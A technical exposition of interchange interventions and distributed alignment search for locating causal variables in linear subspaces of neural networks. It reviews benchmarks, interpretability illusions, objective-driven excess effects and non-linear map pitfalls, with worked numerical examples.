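Training repeats these steps over many pairs and changes only the rotation, never the network's weights. Steps 4 and 5 replace h_b with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where the columns of P are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the swapped subspace. Pᵀ measures how far the source differs from the base along those directions, and P turns the result back into neuron activations. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value.

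The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the program's. When there are several variables, DAS gives each its own block of rotated coordinates. The subspaces are therefore perpendicular by construction, not as an empirical result.

### A swap in two neurons

In the earlier rotated example, h = ((a−b)/√2, (a+b)/√2), the base input (a, b) = (2, 3) has representation h_b = (−0.71, 3.54), and the source input (7, 1) has h_s = (4.24, 5.66). Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives (4.24, 3.54), which corresponds to a = 5.5 and b = −0.5, values that occur in neither input.

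To swap along a's own line, let P be the single column (1, 1)/√2. The source is 5 units further along this line than the base, so the swap adds 5(1, 1)/√2 and gives (2.83, 7.07). This point encodes a = 7 and b = 3, as intended.

DAS has no direct access to a and b, so it has to learn from the network's output. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that rotates two inputs, each 0 or 1, by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons. The network outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping the first input should change the output to "true". Copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false". Swapping along the first input's own direction gives 1.88, so the output changes to "true". The network is correct on all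 four input pairs, so only the swap shows that the neurons are the wrong units.

A rotation can't do the same for an oblique split. In the earlier oblique example, h = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1), let the base be (5, 3) and the source be (8, 1). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (8, 3), which keeps b = 3 but has a = 5 instead of the source's a = 7. Swapping along (1, −1), the direction whose dot product with h is a, gives (7.5, 0.5), which has the right a but changes b to 0.5. Getting the correct result, (10, 3), requires an oblique projection in place of PPᵀ. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible map, but the experiments below all use perpendicular directions, so they test only for orthogonal splits.

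### Trained and untrained networks

On the equality task, DAS found subspaces for both variables in the first layer of a 16-neuron network with an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the set of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. With DAS, IIA stayed near 0.50 for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object and makes all comparisons later, although this strategy would solve the task equally well.

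These scores come from the same pairs used to train the rotation. To see how far DAS could raise the IIA by exploiting random structure, Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed the task at chance. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could in networks with far more neurons than the 16 input dimensions. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so testing on new inputs is essential for them.

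### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS needs the number of dimensions k in advance, and trying every k is impractical in a large model. *Boundless DAS*, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns it together with the rotation R. Instead of swapping a coordinate completely or not at all, it mixes the two runs:

(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s, with mᵢ = σ((i − c₁)/β) · σ((c₂ − i)/β).

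Here ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The weight mᵢ is high for coordinates between the boundaries c₁ and c₂. It changes smoothly as the boundaries move, so gradient descent can adjust them. The temperature β falls during training, which sharpens the edges. If c₂ is 100, for example, the second factor for coordinate 110 is 0.45 at β = 50 and almost zero at β = 0.1. During testing, each weight is exactly 0 or 1.

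Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of outputting whether a price lies between two limits. They compared four hypothesized algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm across layers and token positions.

| Hypothesised variable | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
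| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| that, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the pair of limits as a unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca itself was right 85 percent of the time, so the hypotheses about comparing the price with the limits did about as well as they could. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the 4,096 dimensions.

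The subspaces also worked on new inputs. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.94 with those limits and 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Rotations trained on "yes" and "no" still reached 0.83 when the model had to answer "True" or "False". In an untrained model of the same design, Boundless DAS reached up to 0.69 on its original task, close to the 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. Its IIA there was zero in every test of transfer to new inputs or answer words.

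Success on inputs that weren't used to find the directions shows that they can control the output as the hypothesis predicts, but the hypothesis may still describe the variable incorrectly. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace in the language model BERT that appeared to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But they could divide it almost perfectly into representations of the two words (IIA of 0.97), so it encoded the words and not necessarily the relation between them. The subspace for "w equals x" did not contain the identity of w in this way (IIA of 0.51). A high IIA also can't rule out that the swap overstates the subspace's role or acts through a pathway that is normally dormant.

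### Changing one variable and sparing the others

A swap that changes the intended variable may change others too. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures both effects using facts about cities, Nobel laureates and other entities. Suppose a subspace is meant to hold a city's continent. Copying its contents from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer to "Asia", while copying them into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The *cause* score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value. The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.

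Ordinary DAS trains only for cause. Huang and colleagues also introduced a multi-task version that adds a penalty for changing the other attributes. They tested both in Llama 2 7B, along with two methods that select units instead of learning a rotation. One learns a mask over neurons. The other uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a model trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These are the scores for cities that were absent from training, in percent:

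| Method | Isolation | Cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| neuron mask | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| multi-task DAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

A swap with no effect would score about 100 for isolation and 0 for cause, so an average of the two near 50 means little. Ordinary DAS usually changes the target attribute but disturbs the others about half the time. The multi-task version largely prevents this but has a weaker effect on the target. Larger subspaces generally raise the cause score and lower the isolation score, so if a study reports only cause, swapping more dimensions can make its result look better.

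Country and language remained difficult to separate even with the multi-task training, as did latitude and longitude. The attributes in each pair may share directions, or their subspaces may be separate but not orthogonal. The network might also compute the language from the country, in which case changing the country should change the language even if each has its own subspace. Huang and colleagues mention such ripple effects, but we can't use an isolation score to distinguish them from a shared subspace.

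### Comparing ways to choose a subspace

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, compares DAS with four alternatives on several tasks. Three learn a mask that selects from a fixed set of units: neurons, principal components or SAE features. The fourth swaps the whole vector. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry is the average IIA over layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

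| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| position of the right answer, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| a city's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| the carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

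DAS did best in all these cases, which is unsurprising because only DAS learns its directions from the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues use it as a standard for judging methods that find directions without the hypothesis. Although SAEs provide a dictionary of interpretable directions, their features usually located these variables no better than neurons did. In the best layer, DAS led neurons by 2 to 18 points, so in some cases neurons did nearly as well.

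The subspace results need to be compared with the whole-vector column. For the answer itself, rather than its position, swapping the whole vector in Llama's best layer reached 100 percent on both question sets. If nothing else at that point affects the output, any subspace that includes the answer will have a perfect IIA, so a perfect IIA is little evidence of where in the vector the answer lies.

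### Competing influences on a pronoun

Researchers can also use DAS to look for several influences on one output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short texts that introduce, say, a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model could use the pronoun attached to the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she") or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he"). The paper calls these three influences group binding, recency and stereotype.

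They built three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each, two of the hypotheses predict the same pronoun after a swap and the third predicts a different one. They trained Boundless DAS on 80 percent of the data and evaluated it on the rest, in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Across these models, IIA on the dataset that singles out each hypothesis ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 for recency, 0.52 to 0.93 for group binding and 0.38 to 0.95 for stereotype. Guessing among three pronouns would give 0.33, so the evidence is good in some models and weak in others.

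Trinley and colleagues then froze each rotation and scored it on all three datasets. In Gemma 2 9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99, 0.12 and 0.00, the group binding rotation 0.26, 0.51 and 0.44, and the stereotype rotation 0.14, 0.70 and 0.70. They conclude that recency has a distinct subspace while the other two overlap. The scores support a separate role for recency, but they are only indirect evidence that the other two subspaces overlap. The angles between the subspaces would measure overlap directly. In four of the six models, the three rotations came from more than one layer, so in those models they don't divide a single representation into three parts.

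The paper's headline result, that the three mechanisms together explain 91 to 99.5 percent of behaviour, comes from swapping whole vectors, not from the learned subspaces. The researchers fitted a weighted combination of the three hypotheses to the resulting pronoun probabilities, and the percentages measure how similar the fitted and actual distributions are. For Llama 3.1 8B, group binding alone gives a similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.97 for all three, so a high similarity is weak evidence that a model needs all three mechanisms.

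### A failed search for the carry

When a model adds numbers, the carry seems an ideal variable to look for, because its correct effect on the sum is known. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for it in Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning on example answers and again after the final stage of reinforcement learning. At the end of the prompt, linear probes identified the carry into a column with 71 and 74 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for always choosing the more common value.

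Dalton used pairs of four-digit addition problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, 1234 + 1112 is 2346, with no carry from the last column. If the source's last column is 8 + 8, it also produces a 6 but carries a 1, so the answer after the swap should be 2356. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs, used another 256 to choose among training runs, and kept 64 for the final test.

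| Result | After fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| dimensions swapped, of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| exact predicted answer, 64 new pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| all other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The percentages in the middle row correspond to one and eight of the 64 pairs. A swap with no effect would score zero on this test, whereas a random rotation gives about 50 percent for Alpaca, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The eight successes may therefore reflect a real but unreliable influence. In MIB, a swap with no effect would give the right answer for about a quarter of the addition pairs, so Llama's 65 percent for the carry is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 was at chance on the same test.

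The search could have failed even if the model represents a carry. As Dalton notes, it may have used the wrong layer or token, the training may have missed a good rotation, or the model may encode the carry non-linearly or spread it over several tokens. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, so 1,024 pairs may be too few to learn one that generalises. Alternatively, the model may add numbers without a variable that behaves like the schoolbook carry.

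A second experiment makes a poorly trained rotation less likely to be the whole explanation. Dalton replaced entire vectors, which needs no rotation and transfers everything they contain, however it is encoded. After a small trial of every layer with spans of one, two and eight tokens, Dalton chose eight tokens at layer 27 for the main test. On 64 new pairs, the swap never produced the predicted answer, and it favoured the predicted digit over the original in only 42 percent of cases. Copying whole vectors can also spoil an answer by bringing in unrelated content, but if those vectors controlled the carry, the swap should have favoured the predicted digit more often. The carry may depend on tokens outside the span, or the model may not use the variable that the hypothesis assumes.

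## When a swap overstates or misplaces a subspace

A successful search for a subspace can mislead as much as a failed one, because DAS is trained to find directions whose swap produces the predicted output, whether or not the network uses those directions without an intervention.

### Switching on a silent direction

A swap along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs differ along that direction and changes along it affect later layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions. The inputs differ along the first, called *disconnected*, but changes along it don't affect later layers. The inputs don't differ along the second, called *dormant*, but changes along it would affect later layers.

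Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output y:

h = x(1, 0, 1), y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant (always zero), and the third carries the signal. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden representations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the first two neurons. The source lies 4/√2 further along it than the base, so swapping along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base representation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but the third neuron still has its base value, and the change in output comes entirely from the second neuron, which is zero on every real input.

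Transformer MLPs have many disconnected dimensions, along which neuron activity can change without affecting the MLP's output. The MLP in each transformer block expands a token's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a matrix W_out to return to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected. Activity along these dimensions may still differ between inputs.

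Makelov and colleagues propose two checks that both split the learned direction v into a part that W_out sends to zero and a perpendicular remainder, called the connected part.

1. Swap along the connected part alone. If the effect survives, the direction doesn't depend on its disconnected part.
2. Compare how far apart the two kinds of input lie along each part. If they separate clearly along the disconnected part and hardly at all along the connected part, the connected part is dormant.

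### The position of a name

The checks used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then name John again as the giver of an object. The correct recipient is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small picks this name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads but seemed to contribute little.

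Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the *logit difference*, the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. A reduction of 100 percent makes the two scores equal, and a larger reduction makes the repeated name score higher.

| Swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
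|---|---|---|
| whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping along the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed from the direction. Swapping the whole MLP instead slightly increases the preference. The second check is consistent with this, since the two sentence patterns separate much more clearly along the disconnected part. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and templates.

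The residual-stream direction passes this test. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so the researchers counted as connected only the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads read. The tested direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

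The researchers expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. A connected direction exists because W_out can produce any vector in the residual stream, including the signal. A disconnected direction that distinguishes the inputs probably exists because the signal also enters the MLP, and the activation function roughly preserves the separation. Neither direction requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

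### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that a faithful direction can also have a large disconnected part. Inputs vary along many directions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid directions that the next matrix ignores.

They illustrate this by applying the connected-part check to the third neuron of the toy network. The output depends only on the component of h along (0, 2, 1), and the projection of (0, 0, 1) onto that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this projection gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and so produces only 20 percent of the effect. The check would therefore reject the direction that carries the signal.

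That result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector to unit length. A swap along a line ordinarily uses a unit vector, and with (0, 2, 1)/√5 the output is 5. The connected part of the misleading direction lies on the same line, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect, more than the faithful direction keeps. Neither version of the check can identify the misleading direction in this network. The check is more useful in GPT-2, where the connected directions span 768 dimensions instead of one.

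Wu and colleagues also consider a swap that changes 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets more than 90 percent of these sentences right. In their runs, a single direction reached an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, so anyone choosing a location by IIA would have chosen correctly. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about percentages, but the model here starts with average odds of about 33 to 1, so halving the logit difference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often carry the same signal, and that three components with this effect would together reliably change the answer.

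They also found misleading directions for factual recall, such as one that makes GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping along these directions did change the answer, but the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction would probably fail on other facts and supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer.

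The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery of hidden causal structure. The MLP could contain two subspaces for name position whose effects cancel, and swapping one would reveal them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, since the sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction have exactly opposite effects, but they consider it unlikely because such directions also appear with random weights. Under both interpretations, the MLP as a whole passes on almost nothing about name position, and any claim about what the network normally does has to be consistent with that.

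### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole state into a general test. They start from a puzzle that also appears in the table above, where the residual direction has a larger effect than the entire residual stream that contains it.

Let h_b and h_s be the base and source hidden states, and let Δ = h_s − h_b. Let z be the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer, and let w be the gradient of z with respect to the hidden state, taken midway between h_b and h_s. To first order, moving the state by v changes z by w · v. Swapping the whole state therefore changes z by about w · Δ, and swapping only the subspace spanned by the orthonormal columns of P changes it by about wᵀPPᵀΔ.

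Now divide the space into perpendicular parts P₁, P₂, … that together fill it. Their projections add up to the identity matrix, so

wᵀP₁P₁ᵀΔ + wᵀP₂P₂ᵀΔ + … = w · Δ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

Take w = (1, 0) and Δ = (1, −2). The output depends only on the first coordinate, and the whole swap has an effect of 1. For a single unit direction d the effect is (w · d)(d · Δ), which is largest when d bisects the angle between w and Δ:

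½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62.

The best direction is about (0.85, −0.53). Swapping along it moves the state by (1.62, −1) and has an effect of 1.62, although the inputs differ by only 1 in the first coordinate. Swapping along the perpendicular direction moves the state by (−0.62, −1) and has an effect of −0.62, so the two effects add up to 1. The extra 0.62 arises because the swap converts a difference in the second coordinate, which has no influence on the output, into movement along the first, not because the direction isolates the variable better.

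If w and Δ are at right angles, the whole swap has no effect, but a swap along the direction that bisects them still does. This is the combination of disconnected and dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues describe, so their case is one end of a continuous range.

The derivation also shows that oblique splits are risky because they put no upper limit on a single part's effect. Oblique projections onto the parts of a direct sum still add up to the identity, so the parts' effects sum to the effect of the whole. But an oblique projection can lengthen a vector by any factor, whereas with perpendicular parts, w and Δ set a maximum for each effect.

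### The objective chooses the effect

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. It therefore favours directions that bring this probability close to its maximum, even when the network itself would change its answer less.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the *readout*, the last hidden representation before the output. The output depends only on the readout, so swapping the whole readout has the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect the total effect, T. For a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with input pairs that differ in sentiment, swapping one DAS direction at the readout had an effect of 3.0T. For each model, the median effect over all tasks was between 1.64T and 3.00T.

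They then changed only the objective, keeping the same starting directions. With a squared error that penalised any departure from T, effects differed from T by a median of 3 percent. With a third objective, which matches the source run's probabilities for every next token, median effects ranged from 0.91T to 1.06T. Most of the excess therefore depends on the objective used to find the direction.

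Such a large excess is possible because, on tasks with two possible answers, the direction that determines the answer was typically about 80 degrees from the average difference between the states. This angle, measured before any training, predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2 to 6 percent, depending on the model.

DAS exceeded T even when the researchers changed only the subject noun's number, so the excess doesn't depend on the sentence pairs differing in a second feature. Some pairs did differ in a second feature, such as the noun itself, which could push the answer back and make the whole swap understate the variable's effect. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove the excess, because a direction can overshoot on all of them in the same way.

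Away from the readout, a single token position passes on only some of the input's effect, so the right comparison there is the measured effect of swapping that position's whole state. In six models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small (median 0.04T).

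Much of the excess comes from attention. In the movie review, swapping the verb's whole state at layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while swapping only the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86T. When the researchers held all later attention patterns at their base values, the DAS effect fell to 0.09T. Swapping the learned direction evidently made the last token attend more to the verb, which the natural difference between the inputs did not do.

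Training towards T doesn't solve the problem at these locations, because most of them pass on an effect smaller than T. Training with squared error produced effects close to those of the whole-state swap only when the target was the effect measured at that location.

### The CausalGym ranking

The CausalGym benchmark compares methods for finding subspaces on 29 linguistic tasks, scoring each by its effect on the log odds. DAS scores highest, typically two to three times as high as the whole-state swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code exchanges the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS exceeded the whole-state swap in all 90 combinations of task and model size, compared with 76 of 600 for the other methods. When they corrected the code and retrained DAS in five models, it also stayed ahead on the 19 affected tasks.

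DAS's lead could still mean that it finds better locations. This was tested by measuring whole-state swaps at the locations where DAS scored highest. DAS beat these swaps by as much as its whole lead in the benchmark, so its advantage reflects larger effects at the same locations. At least one of the published findings doesn't depend on the ranking. CausalGym inferred a path that information takes through one model on sentences with words like "ever", and this path also appears in the whole-state results.

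Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same location. Do this alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a ratio to that reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the whole-state swap has no positive effect but the learned swap does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

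In every case, they also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction is the right one. For example, swapping along the direction for name position in the residual stream has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues validated that direction in several other ways. IIA can also miss an excess, because when the subspace swap and the whole-state swap both change every answer, they score the same even if one moves the log odds three times as far.

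Using a whole-vector swap as the reference also requires pairs in which the source's own answer is the intended one. In the equality task, a correct swap of "w equals x" leaves the base's second comparison unchanged, while a whole-vector swap replaces both comparisons with the source's. The low whole-vector scores on some MIB tasks are therefore not evidence that the DAS results there are inflated. For a fair comparison, the two inputs should differ only in the variable under study.

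### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of an interchange intervention allows any invertible map between the network's activations and the hypothesised variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, the test becomes empty. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives a perfect IIA, provided that:

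- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs always produce different hidden representations, in every layer;
- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to place the algorithm's variables in the order in which it computes them;
- the network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. The second means that each input has its own hidden representation, and the third means that some state produces each output the algorithm requires. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore act like a lookup table, matching representations to the states that produce the required outputs, even if the network has no intermediate variable.

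The theorem proves that a map exists, not that it can be learned, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks as flexible maps. On the equality task, IIA with rotations fell sharply in the third layer of a small network, which suggests that the two comparisons are no longer separately available there. With the flexible maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about location. A flexible map also reached more than 80 percent IIA on a network with random weights.

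For the name task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and tested for a variable that encodes the order of the names. The flexible maps reached perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The flexible maps can therefore succeed in models that don't solve the task, where the theorem's last condition fails.

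None of the maps made the equality network appear to store the identity of its first object, although further experiments suggested that a larger map could have. On the name task, IIA was low when the names in the test sentences were absent from the training sentences. Testing a map on new sentences therefore exposes memorisation only if the names are also new.

### What a linear map does and does not guarantee

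A claim about linear subspaces requires the map to be linear. Perfect IIA with a non-linear map would not show that a variable has its own linear subspace, even if the result were genuine. Requiring a linear map also makes the test harder to pass. In the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with a rotation roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and approached 100 percent only in the fully trained model.

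But a rotation of thousands of dimensions is still flexible. Sutter and colleagues note that linear maps sometimes achieve a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, so the map may partly learn the task. The excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured needs only one direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes linear maps that imitate a variable by linking features with no causal relation to it. In one case, which used a rotation followed by a further linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More expressive maps make such spurious pathways more likely, according to the paper. This is a reason for caution with oblique splits, which need a wider family of maps than orthogonal ones.

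Restricting the search to linear subspaces can also miss real variables, because a network might encode one non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in clearly non-linear "onion" representations, but reports no known case of a causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence that models' representations are more complex than linear features, and recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail. The theorem doesn't rule out using such maps, but a success with one needs much stronger controls.

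### States the network never produces

A swap combines part of one hidden representation with the rest of another, and the result may be a state the network never produces naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network's states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

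Swapping coordinates stays within the natural states only if every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the other. The same applies to subspaces after a rotation. A swap is therefore safest when the two parts can vary freely. Even a good split may not allow this, because some combinations may never occur in the training data. In one language model, swaps with Boundless DAS produced states that differed measurably from natural ones. Sparse autoencoders and adding the average difference between classes produced similar shifts.

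A swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. This divergence is called harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. For example, if the next layer uses only the sign of a coordinate, a swap that changes the coordinate from 5 to 2 could create such a combination without changing the layer's output. The same divergence could still matter for a claim about the steps inside that layer, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim as well as the state.

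The harmful cases activate hidden pathways. In one of their examples, three ReLU neurons feed a score, and a positive score means class A. On natural inputs, class A activates either the first or the second neuron, class B activates none, and the third is always silent. The researchers took the average difference between the two classes and added it to a class B state:

(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

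The third neuron computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is now 0.5, and the other two stay at zero. The network answers A, as the hypothesis predicts, but through a neuron that no natural input activates.

Such a change can also stay hidden until the context changes. The researchers added a context signal and a third class, C. The altered state still gave A when the signal was below 0.75, but C above that level. Without the intervention, the signal had to exceed 1 to produce C. A test with only weak signals would have confirmed the hypothesis without revealing the side effect.

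Their remedy is to add a term, the *counterfactual latent loss*, to the training loss. For each swap, they average natural states that have the combination of variable values the swapped state is supposed to have. The added term penalises the swapped state for being far from this average and for pointing in a different direction. In the language model, a small weight on this term made the swapped states more natural without lowering IIA.

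They also trained a version that compares only the causal subspaces, without any loss on behaviour. In an artificial task with ten classes, it reduced the distance between the natural and swapped distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Its directions also worked better on classes absent from training. The task had two known features, so the setting is much simpler than that of a language model.

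Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, because a small deviation can still push a neuron across its threshold. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction can redirect attention even though it never moves the state further than the whole-state swap does. A more direct test is whether the swap activates neurons or attention patterns that stay inactive on natural inputs.

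### What each check rules out

For a claim that a variable has its own subspace, the checks address different ways in which a high IIA could arise without one.

| Check | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| swap only the connected part | the effect depends on variation that later layers ignore |
| swap the whole state at the same location | the effect is one that the network doesn't produce there |
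| test on new names or values, and on untrained networks | the map has memorised examples or learned the task |
| compare swapped states and active neurons with natural ones | the effect comes from a pathway that no input uses |

A subspace could pass all of these checks and still hold a second variable. For example, the code described earlier stores two binary factors on one line, at position a + 2b. If the base and source inputs differ only in a, as with (a, b) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), swapping the line moves the state from 0 to 1, which is a natural state. The swap has the same effect as swapping the whole state, no part of the line is disconnected, and the result holds for every such pair. But if the source is (1, 1), the same swap moves the state to 3 and changes b as well. Only pairs that also differ in other variables can show that the line also encodes a variable other than a.

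## Whether a subspace is one part or several

Swap experiments can test only variables that someone has named. When no variables have been named, a statistical test can still check whether two smaller parts could have produced the spread of a network's representations within a candidate subspace.

### Reducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector f to some of a model's inputs. The feature is active on those inputs. It is *reducible* if some rotation R and shift c split its coordinates into two groups,

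Rf + c = (a, b),

that meet at least one of two conditions on the active inputs:

- The feature is *separable* if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The feature is a *mixture* if b is exactly zero on some share of the inputs, which therefore fill fewer dimensions, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere.

The second condition is meant to cover features that share a subspace but are never active together. Engels and colleagues suggest that latitude and longitude might be separable, while a code with one direction for each breed of dog would be a mixture. A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is *irreducible*.

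Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so the paper turns each into a matter of degree. The *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

the smallest mutual information over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The *ε-mixture index* is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ),

where the maximum is over all directions v and shifts c. This is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band. A low S suggests that a feature is separable, and a high M that it is a mixture.

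In two dimensions a single angle specifies the rotation, so Engels and colleagues can try them all:

1. Centre the points and rescale them so that the coordinates have an average variance of one.
2. Rotate them to each of 1,000 angles. At each angle, lay a 40-by-40 grid over a square six units wide and record the share of points p(a, b) in every cell.
3. Add up p(a, b) log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))] over the cells, and take the smallest total over all angles.

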